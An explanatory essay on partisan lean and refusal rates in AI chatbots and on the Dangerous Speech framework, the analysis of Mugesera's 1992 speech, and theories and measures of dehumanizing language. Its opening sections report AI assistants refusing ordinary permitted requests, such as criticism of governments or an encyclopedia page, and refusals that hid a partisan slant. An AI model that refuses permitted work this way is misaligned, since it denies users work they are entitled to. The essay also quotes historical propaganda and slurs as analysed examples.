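The Washington Post found a similar pattern in 2026 when it put political questions to six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok 4.3 was the most divided. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that 40% of its answers were purely left-leaning and 33% purely right-leaning.

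These tests measure what a model says when the user has not chosen a side. A model that argues against the death penalty by default may still write an excellent speech in favour of it on request. An assistant could also give balanced answers to every question and still refuse to draft one side's leaflets.

An AI assistant can refuse equally for both parties even when the model behind it strongly prefers one. Convovo, a research and design studio, told models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that, through the interface for software developers, Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. In an initial test, the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to choose.

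### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

Refusals have become less common in the tests that allow a comparison. In 2025, GPT-5 refused about a third as many Wikipedia pages as GPT-4.1 did. In 2026, Mythos 5.1 refused less than Mythos 5, and Anthropic also reports that it refused none of 300 harmless requests about elections. However, the Oversight Board's study, published in July 2026, still found that models refused 14% of requests for criticism of governments that permit free speech.

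A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean equal treatment. If a model went from refusing 6% of conservative requests and 3% of liberal ones to refusing 2% and 1%, it would still refuse conservative requests twice as often. The rise in Mythos 5.1's even-handedness score is better evidence of a narrower gap, because the score compares the two sides directly. Anthropic attributes the improvement to fairer treatment of humorous stories with a political point and of requests to persuade the user, but it was testing its own models. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt already called for even-handedness, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent Claude models, so most users may not have noticed a change.

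Most of these tests also leave out what an assistant remembers about its user. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

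The researchers repeated the experiment a week after the election and asked whom users should have voted for, given the issue they cared about most. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most of which favoured Democrats. Memory did not substantially change these recommendations. The change after the election suggests that ChatGPT's reluctance to recommend candidates had been hiding some of its slant. If so, a company that reduces refusals could make its assistant look more partisan, even if it treats requests from both sides alike.

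## What is dangerous speech, and how is it identified?

A company could make its hate rule depend less on political stance by asking whether a text makes violence more likely. In her work on dangerous speech, Susan Benesch tries to explain how to judge that. She based it on similarities she first noticed in the early 2000s in what leaders said before mass violence. She told Angwin it was as if the leaders had all attended "some horrible school". The Dangerous Speech Project gives many examples. In 1915, secret plans to drive Armenians out of the Ottoman Empire referred to uprooting "malignant weeds". In Kenya in 2008, radio broadcasts encouraged members of the Kalenjin ethnic group to "clear the weeds", meaning the rival Kikuyu.

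Benesch found the pattern by studying places where violence broke out, so it doesn't show how often leaders talk like this without violence following. The Project accepts that all human groups use these techniques. That is a good reason for a test of dangerousness to include more than the words.

### The definition

The Project defines dangerous speech as any form of expression that can raise the risk that its audience will "condone or commit violence" against another group. This includes images, songs and slogans on T-shirts.

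The definition refers to risk because it is hard to establish what caused an act of violence. People commit violence for many reasons, which nobody can reliably list or weigh, and attackers often don't fully understand their own. Calling speech dangerous is therefore a prediction about its likely effect on other people. The definition doesn't include the speaker's intent. *Defusing Hate*, Brown's guide published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack, which can make violence look like self-defence even if the person spreading it doesn't want any.

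The definition of dangerous speech includes speech that leads people to condone violence as well as commit it, because even in the largest outbreaks only a small share of people, usually young men, carry out the attacks. A much larger number of friends, relatives and teachers accept or encourage them. Speech that persuades these people to tolerate violence can be dangerous even if it never persuades anyone to kill.

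Violence here means direct physical harm, not discrimination, incitement to self-harm, or the publishing of someone's private details. This protects much political argument, since a call to deny a group some legal right is not dangerous speech merely because the group would suffer. But the Project treats laws as a form of government speech, and argues that Russia's ban on distributing "homosexual propaganda" to minors endangers LGBTQ people by vilifying them. An analyst could judge a speech in favour of such a law the same way, so a policy position can still count as dangerous if it seems likely to encourage attacks.

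Finally, the target must be a group with a characteristic that matters to the audience. Race, religion, class and sexual orientation are common examples, but the Project also includes occupations such as journalism. This range is broader than most lists of protected characteristics and can cover political opponents. Attacks on individuals usually fall outside the definition unless the person stands for a group. The Project's examples are Malala Yousafzai, whom some Pakistanis attack as a leader of subversive women, and George Soros, whom Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán portrayed as a Jewish puppet master.

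### The five elements

To judge a message, an analyst asks how much the message itself, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium each add to the danger. The Project wants people with detailed knowledge of the local language, culture and social conditions to do this analysis, or at least to advise on it.

An inflammatory message need not be explicit. Leaders often use coded language that their own side understands and outsiders do not, which also lets them deny what they meant. Dangerous speech is usually easiest to recognize just before violence breaks out, because by then it often calls for violence openly. Months or years earlier, it tends to be ambiguous.

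An audience is susceptible if it is already afraid, or if hardship, past trauma or a habit of obeying authority makes it easier to persuade. Analysts try to predict the effect on the people most likely to commit violence, and even a calm population usually contains a few of them. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a government building in Oklahoma in 1995, drew partly on *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel that depicts a similar attack. If one such reader is enough, almost any inflammatory text that reaches the public has a susceptible audience, so this element rules out very little. It is more useful for predicting mass violence, which needs many people to take part or let it happen.

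Context includes past violence between the groups, competition for land or water, and laws that put one group at risk. In Pakistan, where the law treats the beliefs of the Ahmadi religious minority as blasphemous, a court sentenced three Ahmadi men to death in 2017 for taking down an anti-Ahmadi sign. A teenager had already shot a fourth man, held in the same case, inside a police station. Hostile speech about Ahmadis is more dangerous there because attackers can expect the state to tolerate their violence.

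A speaker's influence can come from office, charisma, religious standing or being a trusted friend. The person who passes a message on may matter more than its author. In November 2017, Donald Trump retweeted violent videos from Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the far-right group Britain First. Fransen had about 53,000 followers, while Trump had more than 42 million and the authority of a president.

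The medium, including the language, affects how many people a message reaches, how often they hear it and how much they trust it. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Kiswahili with their heads, but messages in their mother tongue with their hearts. If so, translating a leaflet into its readers' mother tongue can make it more dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 rules nevertheless let its assistant translate sensitive text that a user supplies.

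Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous, so a flyer can be dangerous even if nobody knows who wrote it. The analysis places a message on a scale from harmless to very dangerous, but the Project sets no weights for the elements and no cut-off. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on all the facts and still rank a message differently. A company that wanted a refusal rule would have to choose the cut-off itself.

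Judging messages one at a time can also miss part of the danger. Benesch, the Dangerous Speech Project's founder, argued in a 2023 book chapter that hateful speech affects people gradually, through repetition. RTLM, a Rwandan radio station, spread anti-Tutsi propaganda before and during the 1994 genocide. Any single broadcast may have raised the risk only slightly, but a witness at the trial of the station's executives said that it had spread petrol through the country "little by little".

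### The hallmarks

The Dangerous Speech Project lists five rhetorical patterns, or hallmarks, that recur in dangerous messages. The best known is dehumanization. The others are accusation in a mirror, claims of threats to the group's integrity or purity, claims of attacks on women and girls, and questioning the loyalty of the speaker's own side. Every example the Project has collected contains at least one hallmark, but this is weak evidence that all dangerous speech does, because researchers who know the hallmarks are more likely to notice messages that contain them. The Project also warns that a hallmark alone doesn't make a message dangerous.

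Accusation in a mirror means claiming that the target group plans the violence that the speaker wants done to it. The name comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Butare, Rwanda, after the genocide. According to Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice*, the manual's author advised colleagues to accuse their enemies of what their own party was planning. There is no proof that Rwanda's leading propagandists read the manual, but they regularly used the technique. In March 1992, Radio Rwanda falsely warned that Tutsi were going to murder Hutu leaders in the Bugesera region, and Hutu then massacred Tutsi there. Some listeners to the radio station RTLM later learned to use its accusations to predict what its allies would do next.

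This hallmark is hard to recognize from a text alone, because a true warning can look the same. A Tutsi who warned neighbours in early 1994 that Hutu militias meant to exterminate them would have been right. The two differ in whether the threat is real and in what the speaker wants, and neither is visible in the wording. The Project adds that predictions of attack can be powerful whether they are true, false or exaggerated.

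Speech that alleges a threat to purity presents another group as something that will spoil or destroy the speaker's own. A 1931 cartoon in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* showed a worm with a stereotypically Jewish face inside a sliced apple. The alleged threat may be to a culture or a political project rather than to anyone's safety. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, wrote that multiculturalism and Islam were leading Europe to "cultural suicide". Of the five hallmarks, this one comes closest to ordinary politics. Many people who would never condone violence believe that immigration is damaging their national culture, and an assistant that treated this hallmark as sufficient reason to refuse would reject much of what they want to say.

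Claims that outsiders are attacking women and girls are effective at inciting violence because most societies expect men to protect them, by killing if necessary. In 1921, after a report that black men had assaulted white women, white mobs in Tulsa, Oklahoma, destroyed the homes of black residents. In 2012, rumours that Rohingya Muslims had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Myanmar. Here too, the form of a claim isn't enough to identify it as dangerous speech, since newspapers report real assaults every day.

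Speech that questions loyalty targets people on the speaker's own side and may not mention the other group. In December 1990, the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called Hutu traitors if they married Tutsi or did business with them. During the genocide, Hutu also killed other Hutu for helping Tutsi. One of Benesch's recent American examples seems to fit this pattern. It is a campaign advertisement in which the Republican Senate candidate Eric Greitens invited viewers to go "RINO hunting", a reference to "Republicans in name only", as armed men broke into a house. A hate speech rule based on race or religion would not cover this advertisement.

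### Why fear matters as much as hatred

Several of these hallmarks work by frightening people. Dehumanization can make violence seem acceptable, but believing that the other group is about to attack makes it seem necessary. Frightening messages may also spread further than hateful ones, because people who don't hate the other group will pass them on to protect their families.

In 2017, a video that seemed to show a child being kidnapped spread on WhatsApp in India. It came from a Pakistani charity's film about child safety, but someone had cut the ending, in which the child returns unharmed. Mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018 as this and similar rumours circulated. Most people who shared the clip were probably trying to warn others.

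Hate speech and dangerous speech overlap only in part, as the Dangerous Speech Project's *What is Dangerous Speech?* explains. An insult shouted at a stranger hurts that person directly but may never move a bystander to violence. A calm, false report that a minority is storing weapons could get people killed, even though it contains no insult. An assistant that checked only for contempt would refuse to write the insult but might write the report.

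### Mugesera's speech of November 1992

On November 22, 1992, Léon Mugesera spoke for about half an hour in Kabaya, a small town in northern Rwanda. About 17 months later, Hutu extremists began the genocide that killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. By then, Mugesera had moved to Canada, which tried to deport him because of the speech. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Mugesera v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005) includes a full translation.

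**Message.** Mugesera repeatedly told his listeners not to let themselves be "invaded", either by the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of mainly Tutsi exiles, or by Rwanda's opposition parties. In *Words That Can Kill*, a close reading of the Kinyarwanda text, Fletcher (2014) found that Mugesera used *inyenzi*, "cockroaches", more than twenty times and the ordinary word for Tutsi once. He accused his opponents of wanting only "to exterminate us", a clear accusation in a mirror, and called Hutu opposition leaders accomplices of the enemy. Near the end, he warned that anyone whose neck his listeners did not cut would cut theirs.

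The most notorious passage is less explicit. Mugesera described telling a member of the Liberal Party, which Rwandans associated with the Tutsi, that his home was in Ethiopia and that "we" would send him there by the Nyabarongo River. Rwandan schools taught that the Tutsi came from Ethiopia. Boats can't navigate the river, and killers had thrown Tutsi bodies into it during earlier massacres. The passage doesn't use a slur, compare anyone to an animal or mention killing, so someone who didn't know the history could take it for a crude demand for deportation.

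**Audience.** About 1,000 supporters of the MRND, the president's hard-line Hutu party, attended. Many Hutu already feared the rebels and remembered the mass killings of Hutu by Tutsi in neighbouring Burundi. Mugesera addressed the crowd as parents and brothers, a form of "kinship talk" that the Project thinks can make other dangerous messages more powerful. When Rwandan media interviewed people from the crowd in 2012, they recalled the river and the threat about necks, but Fletcher cautions that two decades of publicity may have shaped those memories.

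**Context.** Rwanda had been at war since rebels invaded in October 1990, although a ceasefire was in force at the time of the speech. In the month of the invasion, attackers murdered 348 Tutsi within 48 hours in Kibilira, close to Kabaya. Massacres from then until early 1993 killed about 2,000 people, mostly Tutsi. A week before the speech, President Juvénal Habyarimana had called the peace agreements a scrap of paper.

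**Speaker.** Mugesera was the party's vice-president for the prefecture, a government official and a former university teacher. He spoke with the party's authority and told the crowd that nobody could later complain that the party's representatives had failed to warn them.

**Medium.** A party rally with music, dancing and beer was well suited to stirring up a crowd. A recording then spread the speech beyond the rally. National radio broadcast excerpts, people copied the cassette in Kigali and other towns, and a newspaper printed the text. RTLM broadcast the whole speech a year later, a few months before the genocide.

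All five elements made Mugesera's speech more dangerous, which puts it near the top of the scale. Whether it led to any murders is less clear. Two of the three members of the Canadian immigration tribunal that heard the case thought it had, but the third found the evidence insufficient. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted the third member's finding and still held that Mugesera had incited murder, genocide and hatred. This reasoning matches Benesch's choice to judge speech by the risk of violence it creates rather than by whether it caused violence. Incitement is a legal category with stricter conditions, however, and Benesch proposed a separate test for incitement to genocide in 2008.

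People recognized the danger of Mugesera's speech at the time. Jean Rumiya, a former member of the party's central committee, published an open letter calling it a "true call to murder", and the justice minister issued a warrant for Mugesera's arrest. These reactions matter because it is easy to call a speech dangerous once a genocide has followed, and the judges warned against using the events of 1994 to condemn words spoken in 1992.

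Even so, experts disagreed about what the speech meant. Mugesera said he was calling for elections, and the speech does end with such a call. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal largely agreed with him and read the speech as political. The Supreme Court overruled it, partly because the lower court had imagined an abstract "reasonable listener" instead of the people in Kabaya. The translation was also disputed. The version Mugesera's lawyers submitted replaced "exterminate" with a phrase about submitting people to judgment. Canada deported him in 2012. Rwanda's High Court sentenced him to life in prison in 2016, and the Rwanda Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in *Prosecution v. Mugesera* (2020).

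### Would a refusal rule be censorship?

The Dangerous Speech Project rejects censorship by companies as well as governments, and wants people to use the framework to track dangerous speech and make it less persuasive. Brown describes a Kenyan group that made such speech less persuasive during the 2013 election by sending text messages to 65,000 subscribers, partly to counter rumours. The Project insists that nobody can list dangerous words, because the same words can be inflammatory in one setting and harmless in another. Using the framework to decide what an assistant refuses would therefore depart from its makers' purpose.

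However, they do not oppose all action by companies. The Project describes WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages as an alternative to deletion. Benesch told Angwin that Facebook, Twitter, Google and Spotify had all used her ideas to decide what content to permit, though she knew of no company that had adopted the whole framework. She advised platforms to build software that detects dangerous speech for humans to review, and to allow content that is provocative but not dangerous.

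Much of the case against censorship concerns its effects. People who cannot express their grievances peacefully may find violence more attractive, and nobody can answer a statement they cannot see. When Detroit kept anti-Muslim advertisements off its buses, their sponsor drew attention as a victim of censorship. In New York, where the advertisements ran, residents criticized them and put up their own defending Muslims.

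These arguments have little force against a company deciding what its own product will write. A refusal removes nothing from public view, so the company is closer to a speechwriter who turns down a job than to a censor. That comparison weakens if a few companies come to supply most people's writing tools, as Calvet-Bademunt fears, or if the user can't write well without help. It also fails for requests to translate, summarize or analyse existing propaganda, because the people who monitor and answer dangerous speech need that help.

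The Project's other main argument is that moderators make many mistakes because most harmful content is ambiguous and depends on context. This argument applies at least as strongly to assistants. The Project wrote in 2018 that computers could not tell hate speech from a post denouncing it. Today's models are far better at this, but in 2025 GPT-5 still refused to repeat an encyclopedia page explaining ethnic stereotypes.

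However well an AI assistant reads a text, it lacks facts about the context that a platform has. A platform can see who posted a message, how many people follow that person and how readers react. Benesch suggests using those reactions to identify ambiguous posts that are inflammatory. An assistant has to decide before the text has any readers, often without knowing who will publish it or where. If it refused whenever it found a hallmark of dangerous speech, it would be judging danger by content alone, which the Dangerous Speech Project says cannot be done.

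## What makes language dehumanizing?

An assistant can apply a rule against dehumanizing language without predicting how readers will react, but the rule needs a definition, and there is no agreed one. In *Twitter*, its response to one platform's proposed rule, the free speech group ARTICLE 19 noted that neither court rulings nor academic writing define the term strictly. Most leading accounts come from psychologists and philosophers who wanted to explain how people think about each other. An assistant has only text to judge, so a company that borrows these accounts has to turn them into claims about wording.

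### The main accounts

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, studied why normal moral restraints weaken during mass violence that authorities approve. According to Haslam's (2006) summary in *Dehumanization*, Kelman concluded that killers stop granting their victims "identity" and "community". Identity means being "independent and distinguishable from others, capable of making choices", and community means belonging to a network of people who care for each other. A writer can deny people both without insulting them, for example in a plan that describes deportees only as units to be shipped. But a table of hospital admissions also leaves out everyone's individuality, so Kelman's account is too broad to be an AI assistant's only rule for refusing requests.

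Nick Haslam, also a psychologist, objected that few writers on dehumanization had defined humanness. He distinguished two senses of it. The first covers traits that separate people from animals, such as reason, self-control, civility and moral sense. Denying people these traits is "animalistic" dehumanization, which makes them seem coarse, stupid, childlike or amoral. The second covers traits that are typical of people, whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. Denying people these traits is "mechanistic" dehumanization, which makes them seem cold, passive and interchangeable, like machines or objects.

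Haslam's definition covers a lot of everyday thinking, including associations that hardly anyone would call hateful. In one word-association experiment, he and a colleague found that participants linked artists more with animals than with machines, and businesspeople more with machines than with animals.

Other psychologists focus on mental experience. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) describe research in which people credited only human beings with a full capacity both to think and to feel. They also describe a milder effect, infrahumanization, in which people attribute complex emotions, such as compassion and bitterness, more readily to their own group than to outsiders, but credit everyone with simple ones such as fear. The effect holds for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so dislike alone doesn't explain it. On this account, claiming that mothers in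 some foreign country soon get over a child's death would be dehumanizing, even though the claim doesn't compare them to anything.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith uses a stricter definition, under which people dehumanize others only when they sincerely regard them as less than human. His examples in Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* (2022) include Werner Catel, a German paediatrician who in 1964 defended doctors accused of murdering disabled children under the Nazis. Catel said the children were not human and therefore could not be murdered.

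Smith's early version of this view does not easily explain why perpetrators often humiliate and blame their victims, since people don't try to humiliate creatures like cockroaches. According to McDonald's *Dehumanizing Speech* (2024), Smith now thinks that dehumanizers see their victims as human and subhuman at once. This contradiction makes the victims appear monstrous if they also seem dangerous.

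Kteily and colleagues developed a way to measure openly dehumanizing views. They showed people the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and asked them to rate how "evolved" various groups were. The scale records respondents' opinions, so it can't be used to rate a leaflet, but the idea behind it carries over to text. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, call dehumanization "blatant" if an ordinary observer would readily recognize it. An assistant could apply the same standard to the wording of a draft.

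### Beliefs and words

People can dehumanize without words. In his memoir of Auschwitz, Primo Levi described a supervisor who got oil on his hand and wiped it on Levi, without hatred, as he might have wiped it on a cloth. People can also use dehumanizing words they don't believe, calling others vermin to hurt them while knowing that they are human. Some critics of dehumanization research think this is what usually happens, and that such language mostly expresses intense dislike. Landry and colleagues disagree, and their evidence bears on whether dehumanization leads to violence.

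A refusal rule doesn't have to settle that dispute. An assistant can't know whether a user believes what a leaflet says, and a hired copywriter who believes none of it could request the same text. Smith's definition may have merit as psychology, but an assistant can't use it to decide which requests to refuse as hate speech.

McDonald's definition fits text better. McDonald argues that speech can be dehumanizing even if the speaker doesn't understand it, just as a child who repeats "bitch" without knowing what it means has still said something derogatory. Speech is dehumanizing if it asserts, implies or takes for granted that people are subhuman and worth less than humans. Unlike Smith, McDonald also counts language that reduces people to machines or objects.

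### Why an animal comparison isn't enough

Whether an animal metaphor dehumanizes depends on which features of the animal it brings to mind, so a list of banned animal names would be a poor way to apply this definition. McDonald compares a mother who calls her untidy son a pig with Rwandan broadcasters who called Tutsi cockroaches. Neither meant it literally. "Pig" suggests mess, a human failing, and the son could reply that he isn't untidy. "Cockroach" suggests a pest that multiplies, carries disease and ought to be killed, and a Tutsi listener could hardly answer that by changing their behavior.

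Comparing a person to an animal or a machine can be a compliment. *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "strong like a lion" and calling an athlete a machine. The Dangerous Speech Project also accepts that many comparisons with animals are harmless, but its guide describes several harmful kinds.

Comparing a group to vermin or disease suggests eliminating it completely, as people try to do with both. The Khmer Rouge, whose soldiers killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, called its enemies "microbes" that would "rot us from within". Supernatural terms instead make a group seem stronger than human. Japanese propaganda in the Second World War portrayed American and British leaders as demons and monsters.

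The guide also includes floods and weeds, which present people as a mass rather than as individuals. In 1914, when 376 people from India tried to immigrate to Canada by ship, the *Vancouver Sun* printed a cartoon of a tidal wave shaped like a man in a turban. A century later, the *Daily Mail* warned of a "tidal wave of migrants" in a headline. The cartoon turns a man into the wave, but the headline could just mean that a great many people were coming, as in "a flood of applications". If an assistant treated every water metaphor as dehumanizing, it would refuse a lot of ordinary writing about immigration, most of it probably by people who want less immigration.

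### Where demeaning language ends

The philosopher Robin Jeshion, whom McDonald discusses, also counts demeaning attitudes as "dehumanization." In Jeshion's weak sense, the word means regarding people as inferior persons, and in the strong sense, it means regarding them as less than human. A company that wants to separate demeaning from dehumanizing language needs the strong sense.

The table applies each account to five phrases that a text might use about a group or one of its members. For Smith, it assumes the writer is sincere.

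| Phrase | Kelman | Haslam | Mental experience | Smith | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "less intelligent" | No | Yes, mildly | Partly | No | No |
| "criminal by nature" | Partly, if it denies choice | Yes | No | Only if the "nature" is not human | Probably not |
| "parasites on the state" | Yes, denies community | Yes | By implication | If more than a metaphor | Depends on context |
| "a cancer" | Yes | Yes | By implication | If more than a metaphor | Yes |
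| "it" | Yes, denies individuality | Yes | Yes | No, objects fall outside | If clearly deliberate |

Calling a group "less intelligent" is the clearest case of language that is demeaning but not dehumanizing, since people vary in intelligence and a less intelligent person is still a person. Haslam would count it as dehumanizing because intelligence is one of the traits that supposedly set people apart from animals. That definition may be useful for studying prejudice, but as a test for hate speech it would make almost any unflattering generalization dehumanizing, including many claims about differences in test results.

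"Criminal by nature" is closer to the boundary between demeaning and dehumanizing language. Calling people criminals holds them responsible, which only makes sense for humans, and McDonald treats the belief that all Muslims are terrorists as derogatory but not necessarily dehumanizing. But "by nature" weakens the implication of responsibility, because it suggests that members of the group cannot choose to be otherwise. On balance, the phrase is demeaning but not dehumanizing, unless the text goes on to call the group predators to be caged.

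Whether "parasites on the state" is dehumanizing depends heavily on the target. People often use "parasite" for anyone who lives off others, and a benefit claimant could answer the charge by pointing to years of work and taxes. That answer would not have helped Jews against *Der Stürmer*. The Nuremberg Tribunal quoted an article in the paper that called the Jew a parasite and a spreader of diseases "who must be destroyed". An assistant should therefore be quicker to refuse the phrase when it describes an ethnic or religious group than when it describes people who avoid tax.

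The phrase "a cancer" is dehumanizing when it refers to people. "Corruption is a cancer" condemns a practice and "communism is a cancer" condemns an ideology, but "immigrants are a cancer" presents human beings as something to cut out. Writers can blur this distinction by naming a religion when they mean its followers.

"It" is the least colourful of the five and can be among the most dehumanizing, because it presents a person as a thing with no inner life. But English speakers also call a baby "it" when they don't know the baby's sex, and learners of English use the wrong pronoun by accident. The word is strong evidence of dehumanization only when the writer clearly knows it is the wrong pronoun, as in a text that uses "he" and "she" for everyone except transgender people.

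*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) draws the line elsewhere. Its scheme for labelling posts separates derogatory speech from speech that incites discrimination or violence, and only incitement requires removal. This would leave a demeaning remark online, but it brings back the difficulty of deciding which policies count as discrimination.

### Measuring dehumanization in text

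Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, tried to measure the phenomenon automatically. They studied how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015, using 93,977 paragraphs as well as word associations from the rest of the paper. They chose four components of dehumanization that they could look for in text:

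- **Negative evaluation.** They averaged scores for how pleasant or unpleasant the words in a paragraph are, and used other scores for what a verb implies about its subject and object.
- **Denial of agency.** They checked whether group members act or merely undergo things. Someone who "searched" has more agency than someone who "waited".
- **Moral disgust.** They measured how closely the paper associated a group's name with words such as "sin" and "pervert".
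- **Vermin metaphors.** They did the same with words such as "rats", "termites" and "cockroaches".

The researchers used word vectors for the last two. A word's vector is a list of numbers that a program derives from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|). Its maximum is 1, when the vectors point the same way. Comparing vectors can reveal an association between gay people and vermin even if no article ever calls gay people vermin.

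Overall, the newspaper's language about LGBTQ people became more humanizing, but the word "homosexual" was an exception. By 2015, the words closest to it included "bestiality" and "pedophilia", while those closest to "gay" included "couples" and "marriage". Part of this gap may reflect whom the newspaper quoted. By 2013, it used "homosexual" only for sexual activity or clinical orientation and in quotations and paraphrases. The researchers deliberately kept quotations in the data because editors choose them.

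The method is good for tracking a newspaper over thirty years, but it also makes mistakes that would matter a great deal if an assistant used it to decide whether to refuse a single draft. It scored a paragraph as highly positive because the text contained "supported" and "marriage", although the paragraph's point was that only two of the seven politicians present clearly supported gay marriage. It did not account for the "not" in a report that the Constitution does not protect gay relationships, and it scored a sarcastic remark about gay soldiers and Al Qaeda as if it were sincere. News about violence against gay people also made the language around them look more negative.

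Assenmacher and colleagues had at least three annotators label each of 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. The labels used Haslam's two forms of dehumanization and separated explicit comparisons from implicit denials of human traits. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On English posts, it was 0.58 for comparisons with animals but only 0.28 for describing people as "subhuman", and 0.29 for each of the two implicit forms. The posts were unusually difficult because the researchers had selected ones likely to be dehumanizing. Even so, if people agree this little about whether calling a group childish or cold dehumanizes it, users will find refusals on that ground arbitrary.

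The researchers also tested software on the posts. Standard toxicity filters detected harsh comparisons reasonably well, such as one likening Indians to a virus, but tended to miss subtler ones, such as a joke that the writer's dogs must be Republicans because they all bark when one does. The best system, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on these posts, scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Newer models may do better, but they can't match a human consensus because people disagree about which posts are dehumanizing.

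### What a usable rule has to settle

A workable rule might bar an assistant from writing text that presents people as animals, disease, objects or monsters because of their group, if an ordinary reader would take the comparison to mean that they are less than human. This rule combines McDonald's definition with the standard of blatancy. It would cover the leaflet that calls migrants vermin but not an essay arguing for their deportation.

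A company that bans dehumanizing language has to decide which groups to protect. If the rule covers only traits such as race, religion and disability, it allows an assistant to call Republicans, Democrats or journalists vermin. Twitter's 2018 draft rule, which ARTICLE 19 quotes, also listed occupation and political beliefs. A longer list protects more people from serious abuse, but it also covers "bankers are leeches" and much of the ordinary rudeness of politics. Either list could be fair to both parties, as long as the company protects Christians and white people on the same terms as Muslims and black people.

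The company must also decide whether to count implied dehumanization. In 2017 Jair Bolsonaro, later Brazil's president, visited a community of descendants of slaves and mocked a black man by giving his weight in arrobas, a unit Brazilians use especially for cattle. He named no animal, but the insult works only if listeners think of one. McDonald argues that some slurs also imply subhumanity, because they present contempt as the fitting response to what a person fundamentally is. Ignoring implication would make the rule easy to evade, but covering every implied slight would lead to the disagreements that Assenmacher and colleagues found. A reasonable compromise is to count an implied comparison when the text makes little sense without it, and to leave out mere denials of traits such as intelligence or warmth.

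The rule needs an exemption for text that reports or condemns dehumanizing language. A history of the Rwandan genocide, for example, has to quote the word "cockroaches". The exemption should depend on whether the whole text endorses the comparison. Quotation marks alone shouldn't be enough, since a propagandist can fill a leaflet with quotations from other propagandists. Fiction needs similar treatment, because a novelist may have good reason to write a murderer who uses dehumanizing language.

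## Does dehumanizing language lead to violence?

People who say that dehumanizing language leads to violence may mean that such language comes before atrocities, that people who dehumanize a group are more willing to support violence against it, or that the language causes violence that would not otherwise have happened. Dehumanizing language has preceded many atrocities. To show that it caused killings, researchers also need to estimate what people would have done without it.

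### What changed in Nazi propaganda before the Holocaust

Examples of Nazi propagandists calling Jews rats and vermin don't show whether the language changed as the killing approached. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) tried to measure this in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, using propaganda from 1927 to 1945. They extracted about 57,000 words that referred to Jews from English translations of speeches, posters, pamphlets and articles in an online archive. A program then counted words from a list of 326 terms for mental states. The list included "agency" terms, such as "plan" and "think", which imply that someone has thoughts and intentions, and "experience" terms, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", which imply that someone has feelings.

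The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians. In the years before, experience terms became less common in the passages about Jews. A change this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real trend. Agency terms stayed roughly level, then increased when the Holocaust began, as words such as "plans" and "evil" became more frequent. The researchers suggest that propagandists had come to portray Jews as clever enemies with a subhuman moral character.

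General hostility doesn't seem to explain the decline in experience terms, since words for negative emotions showed no trend before the Holocaust. A general change in Nazi writing doesn't explain it either, because in the same documents, experience terms became more common in passages that were not about Jews. The finding on agency is less convincing because agency terms jumped by almost the same amount in those other passages in 1941. Propagandists may simply have written more about plans and intentions once Germany was fighting the Soviet Union.

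The data are also thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the rest were before the Holocaust. One person selected all the passages, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They call their results suggestive, which seems right.

The bigger problem for a refusal rule is that the program did not directly count comparisons with rats or disease, which a rule would forbid. It counted words such as "enjoy", and an assistant cannot tell from one leaflet that these are becoming rarer. Words about health and purity did become more common before 1941, which fits the Nazis' talk of Jews as an infection, but they measure such comparisons only indirectly.

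### Do people who dehumanize a group support violence against it?

The evidence on attitudes is much stronger. In a 2025 paper, Landry and colleagues pooled earlier research on 128,022 people, most of it from the United States, Britain and Germany. Support for violence against a group had a correlation of 0.35 with openly dehumanizing the group and 0.16 with disliking it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

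People who dehumanize a group usually dislike it as well, so the researchers put both attitudes into one model:

support for violence = *β*₁ × dehumanization + *β*₂ × dislike + error

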